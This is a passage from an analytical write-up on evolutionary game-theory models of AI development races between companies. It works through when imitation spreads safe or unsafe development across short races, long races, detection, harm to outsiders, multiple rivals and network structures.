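A single AS developer takes over with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 1.38 + 1.38 × 1.18), or about 24.9%, compared with 33.3% if payoffs didn't matter. The same calculation gives 40.6% for a single AU developer among two AS ones.

If mutation is rare and equally likely in both directions, the time the population spends in each state is proportional to these two chances. It is all safe for 24.9 ÷ (24.9 + 40.6), or 38%, of the time and all unsafe for the other 62%.

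Stronger selection makes the result much more one-sided. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the safe share from 38% to 0.7%. A larger population has a similar effect because a small disadvantage then counts at many more steps. With 100 developers and β still at 0.01, the safe share is about 0.2%.

### Four ways for two strategies to compete

Traulsen and Hauert distinguish four patterns in games between two strategies. All of them occur somewhere in the race:

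| Pattern | What happens | Example in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | One strategy earns more in any mix | AU against AS, below 51.5% risk |
| Bistability | Each strategy does better once it is common | AU against CS, from about 50% to 76% |
| Coexistence | Each strategy does better while it is rare | CS against conditionally unsafe (CAS), from 61% to 65% |
| Neutrality | Both strategies earn the same in any mix | AU against CAS, at every risk |

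In a bistable contest, each strategy resists newcomers who use the other. One way to compare them is by risk dominance. Of two strategies, the risk-dominant one earns more on average when the rival is equally likely to use either. In symbols, A risk-dominates B if

(A against A) + (A against B) > (B against A) + (B against B).

We can also use this criterion to predict which takeover is more likely. For A to replace B, the population has to pass through every mix from one A developer to Z − 1. Averaged over these mixes, a rival is about as likely to use A as B. Traulsen and Hauert show that in a large population under this imitation rule, the risk-dominant strategy has the higher fixation probability at any selection strength.

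For AS and AU, the left side is 59 + 5.4 = 64.4 and the right side is (121.6 + 68) × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 66%. Here are the results for all six pairs:

| Pair | Favoured strategy |
|---|---|
| AS and AU | AU below 66%, AS above |
| CS and AU | AU below 59%, CS above |
| CS and CAS | CAS below 63%, CS above |
| AS and CAS | CAS at every risk |
| AS and CS | neither |
| AU and CAS | neither |

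CS overtakes AU at a lower risk than AS does because it loses less against AU. In the 2019 model, however, Han and colleagues found that both safe strategies overtake AU at the same risk when the prize is very large and the race is short. AU wins the prize against both, and the difference in round payoffs is small compared with the prize.

The contest between CS and CAS is different because the two can coexist within a certain range. The 63% threshold falls inside that range, at the point where the stable mix is half CS and half CAS.

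A strategy can be risk-dominant and still have little chance of taking over. When selection is weak and the population is large, a newcomer's chance of taking over exceeds 1/Z only if its strategy would earn more than the residents' strategy when a third of developers use it. Traulsen and Hauert call this the one-third rule, and explain that a newcomer meets its own kind about a third of the time during an invasion. By this rule, when the risk of a setback is between 56% and 64%, a CS newcomer among AU developers and an AU newcomer among CS developers both have less than a 1/Z chance of taking over.

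Strong selection makes such takeovers even rarer. At 65% risk, CS developers in an AU population earn less than AU developers until they make up about 29% of the population. With β = 2 and 100 developers, copying mistakes would practically never raise their share that high. A stationary distribution for these two strategies alone would still favour CS, but the population might take an extremely long time to reach it.

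### The prediction for the race

Fernández Domingos and Han calculated which of the four strategies is most common in a population of 100 with β = 2 and μ = 1/Z, so that about one step in a hundred is a mutation. Pham and colleagues report how much Unsafe play the model predicts at its main reference setting for the three risks in the experiment:

| Maximum setback risk | Most common strategy | Predicted Unsafe play |
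|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | AU | 99.2% at a risk of 10% |
| 20% to 60% | CAS | 98.0% at a risk of 60% |
| Above 60% | CS | 1.9% at a risk of 90% |

When the risk of a setback is between 10% and 60%, a copying strategy, CAS, replaces an unconditional one, but behaviour hardly changes because two CAS developers play Unsafe throughout their race. Copying preserves the developers' opening moves, so it keeps a race safe only if both open with Safe. The frequency of copying strategies is therefore a poor guide to how safely developers behave.

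The large change comes at the second switch, where CS replaces CAS and Unsafe play falls sharply. Fernández Domingos and Han put this switch at 60%, but also write that their 60% condition lies just below it. Comparing CS with CAS suggests that the switch is at around 63%. Raising the risk a few percentage points above the experiment's middle condition of 60% would therefore change the model's prediction from almost all Unsafe to almost all Safe.

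At 70% risk, CAS also lets the population leave AU, because CS newcomers can spread once enough AU developers have drifted to CAS. Without CAS, the population would have to cross the barrier between AU and CS directly.

Even at a 90% risk of a setback, CS does not stay dominant permanently, because AS can spread by random drift and CAS can then exploit AS until CS returns. If mutation is rare, the payoffs imply that at β = 2 the population plays CS about 98% of the time, and AS and CAS about 1% each.

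### Why AU gives way to CAS

Since AU and CAS make the same moves against each other and against their own kind, players of each strategy are equally likely to imitate the other unless the population includes someone who opens with Safe.

CAS does better than AU against an AS rival when p is above about 10%, and against a CS rival when p is above about 39%. Which of the two does better overall depends on which of these rivals they face.

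Mutation produces both kinds, and if they are equally common, AU and CAS do equally well when

121.6 × (1 − p) + 118.4 × (1 − p) = (110.4 − 14.4p) + (91.8 − 50.2p),

which gives a p of about 22%. This is close to the switch at 20% that Fernández Domingos and Han found.

At these risks, whether AU or CAS becomes common depends on a very small number of newcomers who play a third strategy and soon disappear. Their influence fades as mutation becomes rarer. In the limit that the shortcut assumes, no third strategy is present while AU and CAS compete, so at β = 2 the two would be equally common at both 10% and 60% risk. Either way, the prediction of nearly universal Unsafe play holds at both risks, because both strategies produce it.

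### Changing the selection strength and the mutation rate

Fernández Domingos and Han varied β with μ fixed at 1/Z, and varied μ with β fixed at 2. As β increases, the population concentrates increasingly on a single strategy, which is AU at 10%, CAS at 60% and CS at 90%. They report that the results are stable over a wide range of μ when β is above 1. Han and colleagues also found that their conclusions for short races held when they changed β from 0.001 to 0.1.

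More mutation pushes the population towards equal shares of all four strategies. In an exactly equal mix, half of all moves would be Unsafe whatever the risk, because swapping "Safe" and "Unsafe" exchanges AS with AU and CS with CAS, which leaves the mix unchanged.

Noise therefore lowers the predicted amount of Unsafe play at 10% and 60% risk and raises it at 90%. With enough noise, the model predicts moderate Unsafe play at all three risks. The setting that best matches the human data, β = 0.01 and μ = 0.05, has this much noise. This match supports the theory less than a match at β = 2 would, because the strategies' payoffs influence the prediction much less at β = 0.01.

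### Removing one strategy at a time

To test each strategy's effect, Fernández Domingos and Han also ran versions of the model with only three of the four, using weaker selection and more mutation (β and μ both 0.1). They report the same pattern in every version: the population was near AU at 10% risk and shifted towards CAS at 60% and CS at 90%. AS remained negligible throughout.

This description can be literally true only of versions that include the strategy it mentions. For example, the population can't shift towards CS at 90% if CS is missing. The payoffs show what strong selection would do in each case.

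Without AU, CAS takes over at 10% risk. Nearly every move is still Unsafe, even though no developer is unconditionally unsafe.

Without AS, only CS newcomers can separate AU from CAS, so the switch point between them moves from about 20% to 39%. Behaviour again barely changes.

Without CAS, the strategies are the same as in the 2019 model, and AU and CS are almost evenly matched at 60% risk because CS becomes risk-dominant at 59%. The prediction that nearly all play will be Unsafe at 60% risk therefore depends heavily on CAS, which Fernández Domingos and Han added after seeing how people played.

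Removing CS has the largest effect. At a 90% risk of a setback, the remaining strategies settle into a stable mix of about 95% CAS and 5% AS, in which about nine moves in ten are Unsafe. AS can't spread further because CAS exploits it so well. A high risk of a setback makes the population safe only if some developers open with Safe and respond when a rival doesn't play Safe.

### Rules that respond to the distance between rivals

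Which strategy spreads may depend on which strategies the model includes. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they left out an important one. Their data suggest that some people became more likely to play Unsafe when they fell far enough behind, which CS and CAS only approximate.

The approximation is exact for the simplest distance rules. A CS developer is behind only when its rival's last move was Unsafe, so copying that move is the same as playing Unsafe when behind and Safe otherwise. Similarly, a CAS developer plays Unsafe unless it is ahead. Both equivalences hold against any rival, as long as the copying developer makes no mistakes. After a mistake, a developer that watches the distance would correct the gap, but one that only copies would not.

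More complex distance rules can change the prediction. For example, a developer could play Safe until it falls behind and then play Unsafe until it is ahead. Against AS, AU and CS, this overtaking rule makes the same moves as CS. Against CAS, however, the developer keeps playing Unsafe after drawing level in round two, and CAS copies it. The two finish level, and the developer expects to earn 67 − 58.5p.

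At 60% risk, a developer using the overtaking rule earns 31.9 points against CAS developers, who earn 27.2 against each other, so the rule can spread among them. Once it is common, its users play Safe with each other and earn 59. Against them, a CAS newcomer would earn 31.9 and an AU newcomer 47.4, so neither strategy can spread again directly.

Adding this rule reverses the prediction at 60%. If mutation is rare, a population of 100 with β = 2 would spend about 96% of its time in states where everyone plays Safe, whereas with only the original four strategies and the same settings, it would spend practically all of its time in states where everyone plays Unsafe. More frequent mutation would weaken the reversal by introducing more AS developers for CAS to exploit.

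At lower risks, between about 11% and 50%, the same rule can still displace CAS, but AU then displaces that rule because racing ahead of a developer who opens with Safe earns more than 59 points. CAS would no longer be the most common strategy at any level of risk.

The predictions are more robust at the two extremes of risk. At 10% risk, the overtaking rule can't spread against either AU or CAS, and at 90% risk, the population is already safe without it.

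## When does the strategy that spreads leave developers worse off?

Imitation spreads the strategy that earns more than the alternatives in the current population, which isn't always the one that earns most when everybody uses it. In the 2026 game, when the maximum setback risk p is 60%, imitation spreads Unsafe play that earns developers less than half of what they would get if they all played Safe. In the 2020 version of their model, Han and colleagues identified a "dilemma zone", the range of risk in which imitation reduces developers' average payoff, and found that it depends on the length of the race. In a long race, imitation can even reduce developers' earnings by making them too cautious.

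### How the 2020 race differs

The 2020 race has a fixed finish line instead of a random number of rounds. A developer who always plays Safe reaches it after W rounds. Unsafe work is s times as fast, so a developer who always plays Unsafe needs W/s rounds, or about 67 if W is 100 and s is 1.5. The first developer to finish wins a prize B, and two who finish together split it.

In the 2020 model, as in the 2026 game, developers share revenue b in every round and Safe work costs c. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the round payoffs are the same in both. The 2020 model also includes a chance that others find out about a developer's Unsafe work, which the first calculations below set to zero. Its strategies are always safe (AS), always unsafe (AU) and conditionally safe (CS). It does not include conditionally unsafe (CAS).

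The biggest difference is that Han and colleagues divide each developer's total earnings by the number of rounds in the race. Two Safe developers split the prize B after W rounds, so each earns B/2W per round. Two Unsafe developers split the same prize after W/s rounds, so each earns sB/2W per round, which is 50% more when s is 1.5.

This gives the following average payoffs per round:

| | against AS | against AU | against CS |
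|---|---|---|---|
| AS earns | B/2W + 1 | 0.6 | B/2W + 1 |
| AU earns | (1 − p) × (sB/W + 2.4) | (1 − p) × (sB/2W + 2) | (1 − p) × (sB/W + 2 + 0.4s/W) |
| CS earns | B/2W + 1 | 2 − 1.4s/W | B/2W + 1 |

The numbers are the round earnings for s = 1.5, while the prize terms keep s as a symbol to show where speed matters. The small terms in the last column and row come from the first round between AU and CS, when only AU plays Unsafe.

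A CS developer facing an AU rival plays Unsafe in every round but the first, yet its payoff contains no factor of (1 − p) because, as in the 2026 game, a developer who finishes behind never suffers a setback. This makes little difference in short races but a large difference in long ones.

### Short races

Han and colleagues call a race short when the prize per round, B/W, is far larger than the revenue b. The earnings from each round then hardly matter and can be left out.

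All-Safe play gives each developer B/2W, and all-Unsafe play gives each (1 − p) × sB/2W. Safe play is better for the developers as a group when 1 > s × (1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/s.

Which strategy spreads depends on risk dominance, the comparison of average earnings when a rival is equally likely to use either strategy. An AS developer gets half the prize against its own kind and nothing against AU. An AU developer gets the whole prize against AS and half against its own kind, and it gets them sooner but may lose them to a setback. So AS has the advantage when

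B/2W > (1 − p) × (sB/W + sB/2W), which means p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 appears because AU collects three half-prizes from the two kinds of rival, while AS collects only one. When s is 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%, and they divide the range of risk into three zones:

| Maximum setback risk | What spreads | What pays developers more | Han and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | innovation zone |
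| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe | dilemma zone |
| above 78% | Safe | Safe | compliance zone |

For example, in a race with W = 100, a prize of 10,000 and p = 60%, developers who all play Safe earn 51 points per round. A single AU developer among them would earn about 61, so others would copy it. Once they had all switched to AU, each would earn only 30.8. A developer who then switched back to AS alone would earn even less, 0.6.

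The loss from imitation grows as the risk rises through the dilemma zone, because the payoff from Unsafe play falls while the payoff from Safe play stays the same. The loss is largest just before the population switches to Safe.

Below a risk of about 67%, or 1 − 1/(2s), the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma because an AU developer does better than the others even when everyone else is always safe. Between 67% and 78%, an AU newcomer among AS developers earns less than they do, so the race is a stag hunt in which Unsafe play is the more likely outcome. In the stag hunt range, regulators might need only a temporary rule that gets everyone to play Safe, at least with these three strategies. At lower risks, developers would go back to Unsafe once the rule was lifted.

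Even in the compliance zone, a population that starts out Unsafe may stay that way for a long time. At a risk of 90% in the same race, for example, an AS developer earns less than its AU rivals until about 17% of the population plays AS.

Faster Unsafe work raises both thresholds. If s is 3, all-Safe play gives a higher payoff only when the risk is above 67%, and AS overtakes AU only at 89%. The dilemma zone narrows, but only because more of the range now falls in the innovation zone.

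### Why copying doesn't help in a short race

In most repeated games, copying protects cooperation. A tit-for-tat player loses a little to a defector in the first round, then defects too and loses nothing more, so the loss is trivial if there are many rounds.

In a short race, CS falls half a step behind an AU rival in the first round and never catches up, so the AU developer wins the prize. Copying raises CS's earnings per round from 0.6 to about 2 in the example above, but the prize is worth 150 points per round to the AU developer.

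The thresholds for the two safe strategies are therefore nearly identical. With W = 100, AS overtakes AU at a risk of 77.5%, and CS does so at 76.9%. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, confirm that adding a copying strategy doesn't make short races safer. Their version of the race ends at random, so the result doesn't depend on a fixed finishing line. This finding led them to study rewards and punishments instead.

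The threat to copy an Unsafe rival does not deter it, because CS can act on the threat only after the rival has taken a winning lead.

### Long races

If the prize stays the same size and the race gets longer, the prize per round shrinks until the round earnings matter more. For a very long race, the payoffs become:

| | against AS | against AU | against CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS earns | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
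| AU earns | 2.4 × (1 − p) | 2 × (1 − p) | 2 × (1 − p) |
| CS earns | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The loss of the first round no longer matters, so CS now does far better than AS against an AU rival. CS overtakes AU when

1 + 2 > (1 − p) × (2 + 2), which means p > 25%.

Always playing safe (AS) overtakes always playing unsafe (AU) only when 1 + 0.6 > (1 − p) × (2.4 + 2), which means the risk of a setback, p, must be above about 64%. But developers are better off all playing safe than all playing unsafe when 1 > 2 × (1 − p), which requires only that p be above 50%. When the risk is between 50% and about 64%, AU therefore spreads even though developers would be better off if they all played safe.

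Copying therefore has opposite effects on either side of 50%. Between 50% and 64%, the developers would earn more if they all played Safe, but a population with only AS and AU would drift towards Unsafe. Adding CS makes it drift towards Safe instead.

When the risk of a setback is between 25% and 50%, CS beats AU and the population tends to play Safe, although the developers would earn more if they all played Unsafe. At 40%, for example, developers earn 1 point per round if they all use CS and 1.2 if they all use AU. With 100 developers, a selection strength of 0.1 and rare mutation, the payoffs imply that the population spends about 73% of its time using CS, 14% using AU and 13% using AS, so it plays Safe about 86% of the time.

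Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking needs encouragement in this part of a long race. Similarly, *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) finds that rewards and punishments, which cost money to provide, can increase cooperation and still lower welfare. In the long race, developers lose out even without an incentive scheme, because at these risks Safe work costs them more than it saves.

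Without detection, this range runs from a risk of c/b, where CS overtakes AU, to 2c/b, above which all-Safe play pays developers more. Neither edge depends on speed, because two developers who work at the same pace share the same revenue whether that pace is fast or slow. By both playing Unsafe, they save only the cost of safety work. If that cost were half the revenue, all-Safe play would not pay developers more at any risk.

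The change from short to long is gradual. With a prize of 10,000 and no detection, the thresholds move like this:

| Rounds a Safe developer needs | All-Safe pays more above | AS overtakes AU at | CS overtakes AU at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 78% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 75% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 68% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 64% | 25% |

CS makes developers too cautious, by their own measure, once a race takes more than about 9,100 rounds. At that length, the prize is worth about 1.1 points per round, roughly a quarter of the revenue. Whether a real race counts as long depends on this ratio of prize to revenue. A company that earns a lot from its current products and expects only a modest prize for being first is in a long race, even if the race ends next year.

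### How solid is the excess caution?

The result for long races depends on the rule that the loser can't suffer a setback. A CS developer facing an AU rival plays Unsafe in practically every round and still earns the full 2 points per round. Han and colleagues describe the setback risk as growing with a developer's own share of Unsafe rounds. If that applied to the loser as well, CS would earn only 2 × (1 − p) against AU. It would then overtake AU at a setback risk of 50%, the same risk at which all-Safe play starts to earn more, so there would be no excess caution.

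The loss to developers also depends on the population using a single strategy at a time, as the rare-mutation shortcut assumes. When the risk p is below 50%, CS and AU each earn more than the other when they are rare. An AU developer earns 2 × (1 − p) points per round against either strategy, while a CS developer earns 2 against AU but only 1 against another CS developer. The two strategies earn the same when the share of CS developers is 2p, which is 80% at a risk of 40%. Developers in that mix average 1.2 points per round, the same as if they all played AU. They are worse off only if chance moves the population from this mix to all CS, which is less likely under stronger selection.

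Adding the missing fourth strategy, CAS, would shrink the range of p in which copying leads to excess caution, and might eliminate it. When CAS meets CS in a long race, they swap moves and each averages 1.5 points per round before any setback. CAS has played Unsafe in half the rounds, so if it wins or ties it can expect 1.5 × (1 − p/2). That is more than the 1 point a CS developer earns against another CS developer until p reaches 67%. CS would overtake CAS at a value of p between 36% and 50%, depending on how often the two tie.

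Copying can make developers more cautious than is best for their joint earnings, but only under specific assumptions. The dilemma in short races arises under much broader conditions, requiring only a large prize for the winner and a moderate risk.

### The effect of being found out

Suppose that in each round, others discover a developer's Unsafe work with probability q. The developer then earns nothing in that round, and a Safe rival takes all the revenue. With the same numbers as before, the round payoffs become:

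- Safe against Unsafe: 0.6 + 2.4q
- Unsafe against Safe: 2.4 × (1 − q)
- Unsafe against Unsafe: 2 × (1 − q²)

When an Unsafe developer is caught, its revenue goes to its Safe rival. If both developers play Unsafe and only one is caught, the other takes the full revenue, so the pair loses money only when both are caught.

In a short race, the chance of being found out has almost no effect. Being found out costs a developer one round's revenue, but it doesn't slow the developer down or disqualify it from the prize. The short-race thresholds don't contain q. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, with W = 100 and a setback risk of 60%, AU still dominated the population even though developers had a 50% chance of being found out in every round. The short-race results would be the same even if discovery also cost the developer its revenue in later rounds.

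In a long race, round earnings are nearly everything, so detection works:

| Chance of being found out | AS overtakes AU at | CS overtakes AU at | All-Safe pays more above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 25% | 50% |
| 25% | 40% | 23% | 47% |
| 50% | any risk | 17% | 33% |
| 75% | any risk | any risk | any risk |

AS gains most because it picks up the revenue its rivals lose when they are caught. CS responds to an Unsafe rival by playing Unsafe, so it can also be caught. Once the chance of detection passes about 39%, AS beats AU at a lower setback risk than CS does.

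Han and colleagues note that heavy monitoring removes the dilemma zone but lowers developers' earnings. At a setback risk of 10%, two AU developers each earn 1.8 points per round without monitoring and about 0.8 with a 75% chance of detection. Safe play earns 1 in both cases. Monitoring removes the conflict between individual and joint interest by making Unsafe play worse, without making anyone better off. They therefore favour less monitoring in the long-race dilemma zone. At high setback risks, they find that an intermediate level of monitoring gives the highest average earnings.

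This judgement counts the revenue that caught developers lose as a loss to society and leaves out the accidents that monitoring prevents outside the race. A regulator would probably count both differently. The finding about short races doesn't depend on this accounting. It implies that when the prize is large, a penalty works only if it puts the prize or the developer's speed at risk.

### Why the 2026 game has a lower threshold

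All-Safe play gives developers a higher payoff once the risk exceeds 13% in the 2026 game, compared with 33% in the short race of 2020. The round payoffs are the same in both, so the difference must come from the prize.

To compare the two directly, give the 2020 race the 2026 prize of 100 and let W be nine rounds:

| | Two Safe developers | Two Unsafe developers, before setbacks | All-Safe pays more above |
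|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rules | 59 points each in 9 rounds, 6.6 per round | 62 points each in 6 rounds, 10.3 per round | 37% |
| 2026 rules | 59 points each in 9 rounds | 68 points each in 9 rounds | 13% |

In the 2026 game, speed affects who wins but not when the race ends. Two developers who both play Unsafe end in the same tie, at the same time, as two who both play Safe, and they gain only 9 points in round earnings for taking the risk. Under the 2020 rules, they also get the prize three rounds sooner than two Safe developers would.

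Finishing sooner is valuable in the 2020 model because the model divides earnings by the number of rounds. If developers cared about total earnings instead, two AU developers in the example would get 62 points and two AS developers 59, and all-Safe play would earn more at any risk above 5%. As the prize grew, that threshold would fall to zero. The whole innovation zone of the short race therefore comes from the value of finishing sooner.

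Counting earnings per round makes sense if a developer can start another race as soon as it finishes one, as a company releasing a series of products might, but less so for a single decisive race, where there may be no next round. The 2026 rules seem to suit that case better, and under them Unsafe play benefits both developers in far fewer cases.

Developers compete for the prize in similar ways in the two models. If the short race uses totals instead of averages, AS overtakes AU at a risk of two thirds, close to the 66% threshold in the 2026 game. The models differ mainly in when all-Unsafe play is good for the developers, and much less in when it spreads.

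Of the three risks that Fernández Domingos and Han tested in the 2026 game, 10% falls in the innovation zone, 60% in the dilemma zone and 90% in the compliance zone. Excess caution doesn't arise, because CS overtakes AU only at a risk of 59%, well above the risk at which all-Safe play becomes the better outcome for both developers.

### Whose welfare does the model measure?

Han and colleagues describe their results in terms of "social welfare", which they define as the average benefit across a population that consists only of developers. The payoff matrix leaves out users, bystanders and future generations, so a disaster that ruined one developer and harmed millions of other people would count only as the loss of that developer's earnings.

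The term "innovation zone" is therefore misleading. If Unsafe work is three times as fast as Safe work, the innovation zone in a short race extends to a risk of 67%. At 60%, all-Unsafe play ranks above all-Safe play in the model even though each developer is more likely than not to suffer a disaster. That may be a sensible gamble for a company that can lose only its investment, but we can conclude very little from this about whether society should allow it.

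In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expect companies to invest too little in preventing certain harms from AI. The harm often falls on outsiders. For example, a biased tool for assessing the risk posed by criminal defendants harms the defendants, not the courts that buy it. Some harms are too diffuse to trace to one company, and others would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for.

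The thresholds are easy to adjust if outsiders' losses are proportional to the developer's. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), which models firms that risk a security breach when they deploy capable AI, multiplies the firm's expected loss by 1 + e, where e is the harm to others for each unit the firm loses. With the same adjustment here, the risk above which all-Safe play is better is divided by 1 + e:

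| Outsiders lose | Short race, s = 1.5 | Long race | 2026 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 33% | 50% | 13% |
| as much as the developer | 17% | 25% | 7% |
| ten times as much | 3% | 5% | 1% |

In the 2026 game, when the risk of a setback is 10%, developers do slightly better if they all play Unsafe than if they all play Safe. But all-Safe play would be better overall if a setback made outsiders lose at least about a third as much as the developer. The small advantage to developers is therefore a poor argument for allowing mutual Unsafe play.

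The model also leaves out the gains that outsiders can get from faster development. Members of the 2020 team, writing in The Conversation, mention better cancer diagnosis and climate modelling as benefits that heavy regulation could delay. If such benefits were large, counting them would move the thresholds back up.

In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), counting harm to consumers also does not always raise the best level of investment in safety. That harm grows with how much firms produce, and safety work that lowers a firm's costs leads it to produce more.

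Later evolutionary models have started to include other groups. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), regulators are players with their own incentives, and users can refuse an AI system they don't trust, which gives them some influence over developers. But the model still leaves out some of the people at risk, such as the defendant in the example of the biased tool, who can't refuse the system.

Han and colleagues answer the objection by extending their model so that a Safe rival also loses some or all of its earnings in a setback. The extension leaves the short-race zones unchanged, but it still counts only developers' losses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) separates harm that falls entirely on third parties, which racers have no reason to consider, from harm that all the racers share.

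The objection affects the team's policy advice unevenly. In The Conversation, the team calls short races "sprints" and long ones "marathons", and recommends regulating sprints first. Harm to outsiders supports this advice for sprints, because it widens the dilemma zone by lowering the risk at which Safe play becomes better, but does not stop Unsafe play from spreading.

The advice to leave marathons alone is weaker. In a long race without detection, copying spreads safety once the risk reaches 25%, and the case for encouraging risk-taking applies between 25% and 50%. If outsiders lose as much as the developer, all-Safe play is better for society from 25%, so that case no longer holds. If they lose more, Unsafe play spreads at some risks below 25% where Safe play would be better for society, so marathons would need regulation too.

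## Do the predictions hold with more rivals or shared harm?

The races described so far have two developers, and a setback ruins only the developer that suffers it. But several companies are competing to build advanced AI, and an accident at one could harm the rest. In a short race, extra rivals make safe play much harder to sustain. Shared harm has a smaller effect, but it removes the protection a copying developer gets from finishing just behind.

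In other models, a single catastrophe would ruin everyone. These models differ on whether self-interest would then restrain developers, mainly because they use different assumptions about what a developer achieves by slowing down.

### More rivals in a short race

Han and colleagues extend their 2020 model to a race between N developers, who split the prize if they finish together. In a short race, only the prize matters. If everyone is always safe (AS), each gets 1/N of it. If some are always unsafe (AU), they finish first and split the prize, and the safe developers get none.

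To find out which strategy has the advantage, Han and colleagues add up what each earns across all possible mixes of the group. AS earns something in only one mix, the one where everybody is safe. AU earns the whole prize when it is the only unsafe developer, half when there are two, and so on down to 1/N. These shares add up to

H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

Unsafe work is s times as fast, and its earnings survive with probability 1 − p, where p is the maximum setback risk. AS therefore has the advantage when 1/N > s × (1 − p) × H_N, or

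p > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s).

The results for s = 1.5 are:

| Developers in the race | N × H_N | Safe play spreads above | Range where Unsafe spreads but Safe pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 78% | 33% to 78% |
| 3 | 5.5 | 88% | 33% to 88% |
| 5 | 11.4 | 94% | 33% to 94% |
| 10 | 29.3 | 98% | 33% to 98% |

As more developers join the race, the lower end of the range stays at 33%, because N developers split the prize N ways whether they are all safe or all unsafe. The upper end rises towards 100%. With ten developers, safe play spreads only if an unsafe winner has less than about a 2% chance of keeping its earnings.

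### Why one corner-cutter is enough

A larger group offers more to a developer who breaks ranks. Take a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds and a 60% risk, and leave out the small round earnings. Each developer then expects the following per round:

| | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is safe | 50 | 20 |
| One is unsafe: that developer earns | 60 | 60 |
| Everyone is unsafe | 30 | 12 |

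If a developer cuts corners while its rivals stay cautious, it raises its earnings by a fifth in a race of two and triples them in a race of five. It wins the same prize in both races, but the share it would have received by staying cautious is smaller in the race of five.

Han and colleagues give a second reason why group size matters. A larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that is always unsafe (AU). One AU developer is enough to take the whole prize, and if one developer in ten is AU, a safe developer meets at least one in 10% of races between two, 34% of races between five and 61% of races between ten.

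### Copying in a group

"Copy the rival's last move" is ambiguous when there are several rivals, so Han and colleagues define a conditionally safe (CS) strategy for groups. A CS player plays Safe in the first round. After that, it plays Safe if everyone in the group did so in the previous round, and Unsafe otherwise.

This rule is much less forgiving than its two-player version. If one of five CS developers plays Unsafe once by mistake, the other four play Unsafe in the next round. Each of the four then sees the others' Unsafe moves and keeps playing Unsafe, even if the developer who made the mistake has gone back to Safe, so the group never recovers. In a race of two, a copier returns to Safe one round after its rival does. A more tolerant rule, such as reacting only when most of the group plays Unsafe, would avoid this collapse but would let a lone developer who keeps playing Unsafe pull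 further ahead.

Han and colleagues' calculations don't include mistakes, so this fragility doesn't affect their results. In a short race, CS has the same threshold as AS for any number of developers, because developers using CS still respond too late.

In a long race, where round earnings matter most, copying still works well. With revenue of 4 points per round, a safety cost of 1 and no chance of being found out, the thresholds are:

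| Developers in the race | CS overtakes AU at | AS overtakes AU at | All-Safe pays developers more above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 90% | 75% |
| 4 | 25% | never | never |

The CS threshold stays at 25% for any number of developers. But the risk above which developers earn more if they all play Safe rises quickly as developers are added, because they share a fixed revenue while each pays for its own safety work. This widens the range of risks in which copying makes developers more cautious than suits them. Four developers who all play Safe spend everything they earn on safety.

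These results depend heavily on the assumption of a fixed market. If revenue grew in proportion to the number of developers, all-Safe play would earn more above 50% in a group of any size. The CS threshold would fall to 10% with five developers, because most possible groups would contain copiers who finish behind and face no setback. The range would still widen, but from its lower end.

### When some developers have more influence

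In the models so far, every developer is equally likely to race against every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead placed developers on networks where each one raced only against its neighbours. Each developer added up its earnings from these races and sometimes copied a neighbour who was earning more.

They compared three kinds of population, with 100 to 1,024 developers. In the fully mixed one, every developer was connected to every other. In the second, developers sat on a square grid with four neighbours each. The third used scale-free networks, in which most developers have a few connections and a small number, called hubs, have very many. Developers in these networks also had four connections on average.

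Placing developers on a grid made almost no difference, and neither did giving each one eight neighbours. On scale-free networks, unsafe play became less common at nearly all the settings tested. In short races, it still won at some risk levels where safe play would have given a higher payoff, but the range of those levels was smaller. These reductions were largest in networks where a developer's neighbours tended to be each other's neighbours.

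A rough calculation suggests why hubs matter. In the short race described earlier, with a 50% risk, a safe hub with 20 neighbours, half of them safe, earns about 500 points per round. An unsafe developer with four neighbours earns at most 300, when all four are safe. The hub's neighbours therefore copy it, and once they are all safe it earns 1,000. An unsafe hub earns 1,500 at first if its 20 neighbours are all safe, but only 750 once they have copied it.

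This depends on adding up earnings across races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, the results were almost the same as in the fully mixed population. In the example, the safe hub would average 25 points per race and the unsafe developer up to 75, so nobody would have a reason to copy the hub.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also added "zealots", developers who always play Safe and never imitate anyone, starting with the best-connected positions. In short races at a 50% risk, making the hubs zealots sharply reduced unsafe play in the whole population. In long races, a single zealot (0.1% of the population) in the largest hub was usually enough to get everyone to play Safe. This happened even at a 10% risk, where developers would have earned more by playing Unsafe.

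These simulations included only AS and AU, so they don't show how copying fares on a network. Cimpeanu and colleagues expect conditional strategies to make little difference in short races and more in long ones, at least in populations without hubs, but they did not test this. The network results also seem more relevant to the wider AI industry, where some firms compete in many markets and others in one, than to the few companies at the frontier. Those companies all compete with each other, which is closer to the fully mixed case.

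### When a setback also hurts the rival

So far, a safe developer has kept its earnings even when its unsafe rival suffered a setback. Han and colleagues relax this assumption with a parameter γ (gamma), the fraction of a developer's earnings that its rival's setback destroys. At γ = 0, a setback harms only the developer that suffers it, and at γ = 1, the other developer loses everything too. A safe or copying developer that faces an AU rival then keeps, on average, a fraction 1 − γp of what it would otherwise earn.

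In a short race this has almost no effect, because the developer who finishes behind has little to lose. With a prize of 10,000 and 100 rounds, increasing γ from 0 to 1 raises the threshold for CS only from 76.9% to 77.5%.

In a very long race, the same change doubles the CS threshold:

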